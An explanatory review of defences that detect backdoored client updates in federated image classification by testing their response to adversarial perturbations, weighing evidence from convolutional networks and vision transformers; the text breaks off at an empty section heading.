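# Detecting backdoored updates in federated learning from their response to adversarial perturbations

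## Federated training, backdoors and adversarial perturbations

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or cars. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results. This keeps the data private, but it also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model assign any input containing a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose.

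One family of defences tests each returned model with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input computed to make a model misclassify it. The server perturbs a few of its own images and records how each returned model classifies them. Backdoored models supposedly put unusually many of these images in the attacker's class, with unusually high confidence. The main example is Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense (AGSD), which Ali, Nepal and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024).

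### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that also gave federated learning its name. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the global model, a long vector of weights $w_t$. Client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent from $w_t$ on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages:

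$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Equivalently, the server can average the changes $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ and add the result to $w_t$, as in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Since the server knows $w_t$, it can compute $w_{t+1}^k$ from the change and vice versa, so "update" (or "submission") refers to either.

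McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two digit classifiers gives a working network. The average performed badly when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but it had a lower loss than either classifier when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data. The second case applies to federated averaging, because every client in a round starts from the same weights, $w_t$.

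Security research often drops the weighting by $n_k$. The server has no means of verifying a client's claimed dataset size, and a compromised client can lie about it to gain influence, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for these attacks, give every client equal weight for this reason. Ali and colleagues also use the plain average of the $c$ sampled models:

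$$f_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} f_{t,i}$$

With ten clients in a round, one attacker contributes a tenth of the result. The attacker can try to cancel this dilution by multiplying its update by ten before sending it. If the model has nearly converged, the other nine updates are small and the new global model is close to the attacker's. But the multiplication makes the malicious update very long, and a server can cap the length of updates. Sun and colleagues tested this defense on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious in every round. A suitable cap stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. Against such a server, an attacker does better with many clients over many rounds.

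### What the server can inspect

The server receives each client's weights but not its training data, so it can't search that data for poisoned examples. However, each update is a complete model, so the server can run any image through it.

Even this much access is not guaranteed. Updates can leak the data behind them: for a simple word-count model, McMahan and colleagues note, the non-zero entries of a gradient can reveal exactly which words a user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) set out a protocol that hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the mechanism compactly. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three clients the server receives

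$$x_1 - m_{12} - m_{13}, \qquad x_2 + m_{12} - m_{23}, \qquad x_3 + m_{13} + m_{23}.$$

Each of these looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum and leave $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$.

Under this protocol, a defence has no access to single updates and so cannot test them. *BaFFLe* (2020) states that all defences that inspect local updates are incompatible with the protocol, and proposes judging only the global model. Other designs try to keep both privacy and inspection. *SAFELearning* (2021) sorts clients into random groups and discloses part of the parameters so that the server can look for outliers. *CrowdGuard* (2022) moves the inspection into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The conflict therefore isn't absolute, but *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still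 says that stronger privacy often removes the information that robust filtering needs.

AGSD assumes the simple case, in which the server can read every update. It also needs to know who sent each update, because it keeps a running trust record for each client. Averaging does not require the sender's identity, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. *RAIN* (2026) observes that defences built on reputation stop working once updates are anonymous or shuffled.

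*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now trains models for its Android keyboard on a new system built around trusted execution environments. In designs of this type, devices upload encrypted data and the training loop runs on the server, as *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains. Clients do not return trained models, so the server does not have to decide which updates to reject in the same way, although poisoned data remain possible. The setting AGSD assumes probably fits a consortium of hospitals or carmakers better than a phone keyboard.

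### Two conditions that define a backdoor

Let $f_+$ be a classifier trained on clean data and $f_-$ a backdoored one. Write $\tau$ for the trigger, the pattern or transformation that activates the backdoor, and $y_\tau$ for the target class, where the attacker wants triggered inputs to go. Ali and colleagues define the backdoor by two conditions on an input $x$ with true class $y$:

$$f_-(x) \approx f_+(x) \approx y$$

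$$f_+(x+\tau) \approx y, \qquad f_-(x+\tau) \approx y_\tau$$

A backdoored model agrees with a clean model on ordinary inputs. When an input contains the trigger, the backdoored model outputs the attacker's chosen class, while the clean model still outputs the correct one. A standard example is a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a certain sticker on it, but reads every other sign correctly.

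Training a backdoored model takes little skill. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains as usual. In AGSD's default experiments, each malicious client does this to a quarter of its data. An attacker with full control of a client can also alter the training procedure or the model's weights.

Each condition has its own measure. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class. Images from the target class are excluded because they would count as successes even for a model with no backdoor.

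Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor because, under the first condition, $f_-$ and $f_+$ agree on every input in a test set without triggers, however large the set is. The attacker trains for this agreement by keeping the clean images in the training data with their correct labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) contrasts backdoors with availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance and which operators can usually detect by monitoring accuracy and similar metrics. The server can't test the second condition without knowing $\tau$.

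In experiments by Ali and colleagues, a visible-trigger backdoor against undefended federated averaging reached 100% ASR on two datasets with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 99% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fell from 93% to 90% on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same attack lowered accuracy from 74% to 64%. The server has no clean run to compare with, so it couldn't measure even this ten-point loss. Accuracy also varies without an attack, and the choice of defence alone moved it between 68% and 74% on CIFAR-10. A drop might make an operator suspicious, but it wouldn't show which client was responsible.

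### Why the largest cluster can be the wrong one

If a model's accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, the server can compare the clients' updates. Malicious clients that train towards the same backdoor should return similar weights, and so should clean clients. Several defences therefore group the updates by similarity and keep the largest group. Ali and colleagues classify two well-known defences, Flame and MESAS, as relying on a majority of clean clients.

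Their own standard setting shows what can go wrong. There are 100 clients, 45 of them malicious, and the server draws 10 at random each round. Clean clients are a majority overall, but the server only ever clusters the ten it drew. The number $X$ of malicious clients among them follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{45}{k}\binom{55}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

Malicious clients are a strict majority when $X$ is at least 6:

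$$P(X \ge 6) = 0.1605 + 0.0688 + 0.0185 + 0.0028 + 0.0002 \approx 0.25$$

A five-five split has probability 0.2455, so malicious clients make up at least half of the sample with probability of about 0.50. Over 500 rounds, the length of the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB runs, about 125 rounds should have a malicious majority and nearly as many should be ties. Better clustering makes the malicious-majority rounds worse, because if the algorithm separates the two groups perfectly, the server keeps only malicious updates. Ali and colleagues plotted one such run, in which ASR rose gradually and jumped in the rounds where malicious clients outnumbered clean ones.

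The seriousness of this problem depends heavily on the assumption that 45% of clients are malicious. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of clients. With the same draw of 10 from 100, a malicious majority then occurs in about 3 rounds out of 100,000. Larger samples also reduce the risk. If 45% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients, malicious clients form a strict majority in roughly 13% of rounds. With 1,000 clients, they do so in fewer than one round in a thousand. Sun and colleagues consider 100 to 1,000 clients per round realistic for mobile devices. The 45% is still a fair test, because Ali and colleagues took it from earlier defence papers and changed only the sampling, but it is close to the worst case for a defence that assumes most sampled clients are honest.

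Defences that rely on majority agreement can also fail when most clients are clean. If clean clients' data differ a lot (non-IID data), their updates may not form a tight group, and *RAIN* notes that defences based on geometric consistency break down when benign updates become diverse. Ideally, the server would have a test of a single update that doesn't depend on how many others resemble it and works without the trigger.

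### Untargeted adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation can be targeted, in which case whoever computes it chooses the wrong class, or untargeted, in which case any wrong class will do. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the simplest way to compute an untargeted one:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

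Here $J$ is the loss that training minimises, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\epsilon$ the maximum change to any one pixel. The gradient shows whether increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM changes every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

Such small changes suffice because their effects add up across many pixels. Take a linear model that scores an image by the product $w^\top x$, with $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$ even though each value changes by only $\epsilon$, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, their CIFAR-10 network misclassified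 87% of perturbed test images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. That network had no backdoor, so high confidence on perturbed images is not evidence of one without a clean model for comparison.

The formula does not name a destination class, but it does favour some over others. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient works out as

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

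where $z_j$ is the model's raw score for class $j$ and $p_j$ the probability it assigns to that class. A wrong class pulls on the perturbation in proportion to the probability it already has and to how steeply its score rises relative to the true class's. If a backdoor makes the target class's score unusually steep, perturbed images should drift that way. If the target class has next to no probability on ordinary images, the pull may be too weak to notice.

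Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM turned out to underestimate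 a model's worst-case vulnerability.

That shortcoming may not matter much for detecting backdoors. The server needs perturbed images that clean and backdoored updates classify differently, not worst-case perturbations, and generating them must take little enough computation to repeat every round. AGSD uses FGSM, which needs one gradient step and, according to Ali and colleagues, also transfers well to other models.

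### The argument in six premises

To get from these definitions to a working detector, all of the following have to hold, at least approximately.

1. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Training on triggered images teaches the network to let a small pattern override the rest of the picture, so a short route should lead from almost any image into the target class. Ali and colleagues conjecture that backdoor features create local minima which produce the effect.

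2. An untargeted perturbation tends to find the shortcut. The server doesn't know the trigger, and its perturbation will look nothing like it. The gradient on ordinary images has to lean towards the target class anyway.

3. Clean updates show no similar pull. There is an old reason for doubt here. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a clean CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog", and five of the ten classes never came up. Noise is not a perturbed photograph, but a clean network can evidently have a favourite class.

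4. One round of local training is enough to make the pull visible. A malicious client starts from the shared global model and trains only briefly. The premise can also fail from the other side: once a backdoor has entered the global model, clean clients start from backdoored weights as well, and an honest update may carry the shortcut.

5. Perturbations computed on the average model carry over to single updates. AGSD perturbs its images once per round, on the preliminary aggregate (the average of all updates before it rejects any), and shows the same images to every update. Transfer between models is well documented. Where two of their networks with different designs both misclassified an image, Goodfellow and colleagues found that they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Updates from one round have the same design and the same starting weights, so they should agree more often still.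 That cuts both ways, since a detector needs clean and backdoored updates to disagree.

6. A few images, even unrelated ones, suffice. AGSD's default held-out set, the images the server owns and perturbs, has 50 of them, and Ali and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 photographs on traffic-sign models. Dao and colleagues deny the server any clean validation data, because they think such data would contradict the privacy that federated learning exists to provide. Images from an unrelated public dataset would get round that objection, if they work.

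## Whether perturbed inputs fall into the attacker's class

The first three premises, about the shortcut and whether perturbations reach it, concern single models, so researchers can test them without federated training. They train one clean and one backdoored network, perturb the same test images against each, and count how many perturbed images each network assigns to each class.

The results conflict. In several experiments on small convolutional networks, the models had a strong tendency to classify perturbed inputs as the attacker's target class, but one experiment on nearly the same setup found no such tendency. In vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, the tendency was strong for a few backdoors and absent for others that worked just as well.

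### Bias, sensitivity and class imbalance

Take $n$ images $x_i$, compute an untargeted perturbation $r_i$ for each, and let $p_j$ be the share that the model $f$ puts in class $j$:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + r_i) = j\right]$$

Adversarial bias is the tendency of these predictions to concentrate in one class, so that one $p_j$ is far larger than the others. In an experiment, the researcher knows the target class $y_\tau$ and can read off its share. A server isn't given the target class, so it has to look for any class with an unusually large share.

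Two models can be equally sensitive, in the narrow sense of how easily their answers flip, but differ in bias, which is how much the flipped answers concentrate in one class. Suppose two ten-class models each misclassify 90 of 100 perturbed images. If one spreads its errors evenly over the classes and the other puts 60 of them in a single class, only the second is biased.

Class imbalance can also bias a network toward the target class. Most backdoor attacks relabel the images they poison, which enlarges that class. If an attacker poisons a random 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the target class grows from 5,000 images to 9,500 and every other class shrinks to 4,500. A network trained on about twice as many images labelled "aeroplane" as any other class might predict "aeroplane" more often under any perturbation, with or without a trigger. An experiment that compares a backdoored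 network with a clean one trained on balanced data can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the imbalance.

On CIFAR-10, a perturbed image from outside the target class can be misclassified into any of nine classes. If these misclassifications were spread evenly, about 11% would fall in the target class. On a dataset with 100 classes, this baseline is about 1%.

### Results on convolutional networks

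The clearest positive result comes from Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks infected with WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, using each of the ten classes in turn as the target. They then computed untargeted perturbations for 10,000 images. A clean network's predictions for the perturbed images were spread evenly over the classes, while the infected networks assigned more than 40% of the images to the target class, for every choice of target.

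They report the same alignment on GTSRB and for other triggers, including a faint overlay of a second image (Blend) and a pattern of sinusoidal stripes (SIG). The journal extension, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), adds a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also reports the alignment with both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and under two ways of limiting the perturbation's size.

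*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) provides some earlier, independent support. It ran ten-step PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and averaged the results over ten models. Models backdoored by poisoning were biased towards the target class on the perturbed images, unlike models whose backdoor the attacker had written directly into the weights.

The 40% figure may be closer to a best case than to what a single choice of perturbation settings would give, because Mu and colleagues chose different settings for each backdoor attack. A server has to fix its settings in advance, since it doesn't know which backdoor it is facing, or whether there is one.

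*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports the opposite result on almost the same setup, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with class 0 as the target. Untargeted PGD caused high rates of misclassification for several trigger types, but the errors did not favour class 0. The paper's explanation is that an untargeted attack doesn't constrain which wrong class the image ends up in. The same is true of the attacks in Mu and colleagues' experiments, so this can't account for the difference. Whatever the explanation, a model that shows no bias may still have a backdoor.

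In CIFAR-10 networks of similar size, perturbed inputs fell into the attacker's class in some experiments but not in others. The positive results come from more experiments than the negative ones, but two of their three sources share authors, and at least one of them tuned its perturbations to the backdoor.

### Whether the perturbation uses the backdoor

Premise 2 concerns why perturbed images might gather in the target class, as well as how many do. The perturbation might activate the same parts of the network as the trigger, or the images might gather there for some unrelated reason. Mu and colleagues favour the first explanation. They speculate that some neurons respond to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack on an infected network tends to activate those neurons.

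As evidence, they compared features, the outputs of the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that assigns the class. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the distance between the features of the triggered and adversarial versions. With WaNet, the average distance was 48.1 when they computed the perturbation on a clean network and 15.9 on the infected one. For a backdoor with a different trigger on every image, the average distance fell less, from 40.4 to 28.7.

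Niu and colleagues instead measured distances from the infected network's adversarial image. It lay closer to the triggered image than to the clean network's adversarial image for all five backdoors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the triggered image was around half the other distance or less (0.97 against 2.09 for BadNets, a backdoor triggered by a small patch). On GTSRB, the gap varied a lot, from 0.22 against 1.10 for Blend to 0.87 against 1.18 for BadNets.

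These distances add less evidence beyond the count than they seem to. The last convolutional layer feeds directly into the classifier, so any two images that the network puts in the same class should have fairly similar features there. If 40% of the perturbed images and nearly all triggered images go to the target class, the average distance between the two groups will shrink regardless of why the perturbed images were classified that way. A better test would be to measure whether the features of perturbed images are closer to those of triggered images than to those of ordinary members of the target class. In the two-dimensional plots from both papers, all three kinds of image lie close together.

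The repair method that Mu and colleagues built on this observation is better evidence. It fine-tunes an infected network on its own adversarial images with their correct labels, and then on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor only from 99.9% to 99.3%, while the repair method reduced it to 1.7% and kept the original accuracy. For a WaNet backdoor, the success rate fell to 77% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 5% with the repair method.

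Training a network to resist these perturbations removes the backdoor thoroughly, which suggests that they have something in common with the trigger. But the training also changes the network in many other ways, which might explain the removal. A detector also needs perturbed images to land in the target class, and a perturbation can overlap with the trigger enough to help repair the network without moving the image that far.

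### A theorem for linear models

Both papers also give a theorem for a much simpler case, a linear classifier (logistic regression) with $K$ classes. The attacker adds the same pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training images and labels them with the target class. Both papers assume that the clean training images are separable with margin $\gamma$ and that the perturbation budget is small. Niu and colleagues also assume that the training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the pixel space.

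Let $r$ be the untargeted perturbation and $r_P$ the part of it that lies along the direction of $P$. Then

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\geq\; \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\,\ell^2|P|^4 + \left(\ell|P|^2 + \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\gamma}+K}\right)^2}}$$

A linear model gives the intuition. The score of class $j$ is $w_j^\top x$, and its gradient with respect to the image is $w_j$. Each training step on triggered images adds a multiple of $P$ to the target class's weights, so $P$ accumulates there. An untargeted perturbation follows a weighted mix of the classes' weight vectors, so it contains some of $P$.

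Mu and colleagues conclude from the bound that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, which is too strong. Divide the top and bottom by $\ell|P|^2$ and write $c$ for what remains of the last term:

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\geq\; \frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2 + (1+c)^2}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{\ell|P|^2\,(e^{\gamma}+K)}$$

More poisoned images, a larger trigger or a wider margin all make $c$ smaller. Even at $c = 0$, the right-hand side is only 0.383, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. At best, the theorem therefore guarantees that about 15% of the perturbation's squared length lies along $P$. A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a ratio of about 0.02, so the guaranteed ratio is about twenty times larger than chance, but most of the perturbation's squared length can still lie in other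 directions. The theorem also doesn't bound the share of images that end up in the target class.

The assumptions exclude WaNet, the backdoor behind the 40% figure, because warping an image does not add a fixed pattern to it. Extending the theorem from linear models to networks is a larger problem. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes backdoor neurons as dormant on clean images, with outputs close to zero. The most common type of neuron outputs exactly zero when its input is below a threshold, and small changes to that input then don't change the output. The gradient on a clean image would contain no trace of a backdoor neuron in this state. The theorem can't capture this failure because a linear model has no dormant parts.

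### A control for class imbalance

Wu and Wang ran the control that the comparison of clean and infected networks lacks, but on a different kind of perturbation. They left the images unchanged and perturbed the network. Each neuron's weights and bias get multiplied by a number close to 1, and PGD chooses these numbers to raise the loss on clean images:

$$w \to (1+\delta)\,w, \qquad b \to (1+\xi)\,b, \qquad |\delta|, |\xi| \leq \epsilon$$

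The experiment used three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor, and one with a backdoor whose trigger varies with the image. Under perturbations with the same budget $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, so they were more sensitive. They were also more biased, since most of their errors went to the target class.

The BadNets attack relabelled 5% of the images from other classes, leaving 7,250 training images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. Wu and Wang therefore trained another clean network on a set with the same imbalance, using genuine extra images of the target class in place of the mislabelled ones. Under perturbation, its error rate was about the same as the first clean network's, and it put far fewer images in the target class than the BadNets network did. They also tested a network backdoored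 with SIG, which adds stripes only to images already in the target class and so doesn't change the class sizes. Most of that network's errors still went to the target class.

This is good evidence that a backdoor creates a bias beyond what imbalance would produce, at least for neuron perturbations. It may not carry over to perturbed images, because changing a neuron's bias term can activate the neuron directly, while a change to the pixels has to pass through all the earlier layers first. For image perturbations, the best available substitute is the SIG result from Mu and colleagues, who found the usual alignment with that trigger too. Their result suggests that imbalance isn't the whole explanation there either.

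The same experiment counts somewhat against premise 3. Under neuron perturbation, Wu and Wang's first clean network, trained on balanced classes, also drifted towards class 3. The drift was weaker than in the backdoored networks, but a server that checked only for drift towards a single class would have found it.

### Vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism used in language models. The researchers downloaded backdoored transformers from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and ran five steps of untargeted PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Each test used 3,200 images, and the backdoor's target was always class 0.

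The table gives the percentage of perturbed images that networks assigned to the target class when 1% or 10% of their training images were poisoned. A dash means that Karayalçin and colleagues did not test that combination.

| Backdoor and trigger | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 10% | Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | Tiny-ImageNet, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 14.2 | 19.6 | 0.6 | 7.6 | – | – |
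| TrojanNN (optimised patch) | 18.3 | 17.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 21.0 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Input-aware (varies by image) | – | – | 0.5 | 0.0 | – | – |
| SSBA (hidden, noise-like) | 16.8 | 15.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 69.5 |
| WaNet (warping) | 11.4 | 37.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 32.2 | 20.5 | 28.9 | 41.5 | – | – |
| Even spread | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

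On CIFAR-10 every backdoor is at or above the even share, and Karayalçin and colleagues consider these results closer to the earlier work. But only WaNet comes near 40% at the higher poisoning rate. For TrojanNN, Blended and SSBA, the share hardly changes when the attacker poisons ten times as many images. If the backdoor or the imbalance it creates were drawing images into class 0, the share would probably rise. More likely, these transformers would put 15% to 20% of perturbed images in class 0 even without a backdoor. Counts from a clean transformer would settle this, but the paper gives none. Tiny-ImageNet is similar, with shares of 3% to 5% in five of the six entries, far above the even share but nearly the same for every trigger.

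The CIFAR-100 results support the argument even less. At 5% poisoning, the TrojanNN, Blended and SSBA backdoors all had attack success rates of at least 98%, but of 3,200 perturbed images, only 24, 7 and 1 respectively were classified as the target class. An even spread across classes would have put about 32 there, so a test for adversarial bias would miss all three backdoors.

The CIFAR-100 results also provide some evidence for a causal link. The share for BadNets rose from 0.6% to 5.5% to 7.6% as the poisoning rate went from 1% to 5% to 10%, and the backdoor's success rate rose too. But for BadNets and WaNet, other classes received similar shares of the images, so a server that didn't already know the target class would have no reason to pick it out.

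Karayalçin and colleagues then averaged the difference between a network's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images at each layer, which gives a "backdoor direction". Removing this direction from the weights eliminated nearly all the backdoors, so it does represent the mechanism. They also measured how closely the effect of a PGD perturbation aligned with the backdoor direction, on a scale from -1 to 1.

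For BPP on CIFAR-100 at 10% poisoning, the similarity at layer 7 was 0.84 for images that reached the target class and 0.21 for the rest. For WaNet, the values were 0.72 and -0.18. In these two cases the perturbation seems to use the backdoor. For BadNets, the similarity was 0.08 in both groups, and a difference appeared only in the last few layers. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this late difference mostly to the images being classified as the target class, an objection that also applies to the last-layer distances of Mu and colleagues. BadNets can therefore show a modest bias even when the perturbation doesn't use the backdoor.

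They also ran PGD for up to 15 steps starting from triggered images instead of clean ones. With the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-100, 22% of these images returned to their original class, whereas only 0.2% of clean images had reached the target class. An untargeted perturbation apparently deactivates a backdoor much more easily than it activates one. A server can't use this difference, because it would need the trigger to make the starting images.

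### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the bias toward the attacker's class is largely confined to datasets with few classes and mostly absent when people can see the trigger. They argue that a perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can imitate a subtle warping but not a bright patch.

Their numbers only partly fit this. SSBA is one of the stealthy triggers, yet on CIFAR-100 at 10% poisoning only 2 perturbed images fell into the attacker's class, compared with 243 for the visible BadNets patch. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern either. The highest share, 69.5%, was for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but the share for the same attack and dataset was only 3.8% at 5% poisoning. On convolutional networks, Mu and colleagues found the bias on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, as did Ali and colleagues with 500 images.

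Architecture may explain why those GTSRB results differ from the results for the CIFAR-100 transformers. Convolutional networks and transformers may store a backdoor differently, and defences designed for convolutional networks often work badly on transformers. But architecture can't explain why *Removing the Trigger* found no bias in a ResNet-18, which is convolutional.

The loss that the perturbation maximises and the number of steps could also matter. Under cross-entropy, likelier wrong classes have more influence on the perturbation's direction. Among 100 classes, there will often be one similar to the image's own, such as pear for an apple, that starts with a small but real probability, while the target class may start with almost none. Five steps could be enough to reach the similar class, and further steps would then be unlikely to move the image to another. Street signs have similar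 classes too, so this is at most part of the explanation.

The training also differs in that each malicious client in AGSD's default setting poisons a quarter of its data, compared with at most 10% for the transformers. SSBA's share jumps between poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, which suggests that such differences can be decisive. Higher rates don't always raise the share, though. BPP's share on CIFAR-10 went from 32% to 59% and back down to 21% as the poisoning rate increased. Each setting has only one network, so some of this could be variation between training runs.

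The comparisons differ in all of these respects at once, so they can't show which one is responsible. This uncertainty is the main problem for a defender, because a method calibrated on one architecture and one set of triggers could stop working on another, and the defender couldn't tell from the perturbed answers.

### Backdoors without a single target class

Every backdoor discussed so far sends all triggered images to one class. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target class depends on the image's true class $y$ and is usually $y+1$, so triggered images of class 3 go to class 4. These backdoors work nearly as well as single-target ones, with success rates from 84% to 94% in Mu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

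Mu and colleagues report that perturbed images follow this pattern too, so that images of class $y$ most often end up in class $y+1$. The pull exists, but a search for one favourite class will miss it. Suppose the test set has equally many images of each of ten classes, every perturbation succeeds, a share $q$ of each class goes to the next one, and the rest spread evenly over the other eight wrong classes. Class $j$ then receives

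$$p_j = \frac{1}{10}\left(q + 8\cdot\frac{1-q}{8}\right) = \frac{1}{10}$$

for every value of $q$. Even if all perturbed images followed the backdoor, the overall distribution would be perfectly flat.

A server could look at each true class separately, but it would need a correct label for every image and enough images per class to see a pattern. AGSD's 50 held-out images come to five per class on CIFAR-10 and about one per class on GTSRB.

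*CUBA* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger causes errors with no predetermined class, and argues that existing defences fail against it because they assume that errors consistently fall into a known class. Adversarial bias as defined here depends on the same assumption. This limits the concept more than it refutes it, because an attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer, and one who avoids detection this way can no longer choose that answer.

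### Natural backdoors in clean models

Premise 3 has a more basic difficulty. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoors that nobody had planted. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a normally trained model misclassify most inputs, though people would still recognise them correctly. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched for the types of trigger that attackers use, optimising a patch, filter or distortion until the model assigned the altered images to a chosen class.

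Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model they examined. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard ImageNet network put 94% of the 50,000 validation images in a single class. A deliberately planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. They attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to architecture and training procedure.

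Clean models can therefore also have a class that inputs reach with a small perturbation, and in some the perturbation is smaller than the one an attacker's backdoor would need. It is less clear whether this causes false alarms. Tao and colleagues searched for a trigger for each class, and an untargeted perturbation might miss natural backdoors, just as it missed several planted ones on CIFAR-100. Mu and colleagues found that perturbed inputs spread evenly across classes in their clean networks. But Wu and Wang's clean network favoured one class when its neurons were perturbed, and Goodfellow and colleagues' clean network favoured one when given random noise.

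This makes it risky to use an absolute threshold, such as rejecting any model that puts more than 30% of perturbed images in one class. Comparing updates from the same federated round should be safer. They start from the same global model, so a natural backdoor in that model should affect them all in much the same way, and only a difference between updates would count as evidence. The comparison is harder when clients hold different mixes of classes, because an honest client whose images mostly belong to one class may return a model biased towards a different class from the others.

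## Whether backdoored models are overconfident on perturbed inputs

AGSD's second signal is confidence, since backdoored models supposedly assign higher probabilities to their answers on perturbed images than clean models do. The evidence that this is a separate property is weak, because the quantity AGSD calculates also rises when more answers fall in one class. Other researchers have found unusually high scores for the target class in backdoored models, but these scores reveal a backdoor much more reliably in some experiments than in others.

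### The 500-image observation

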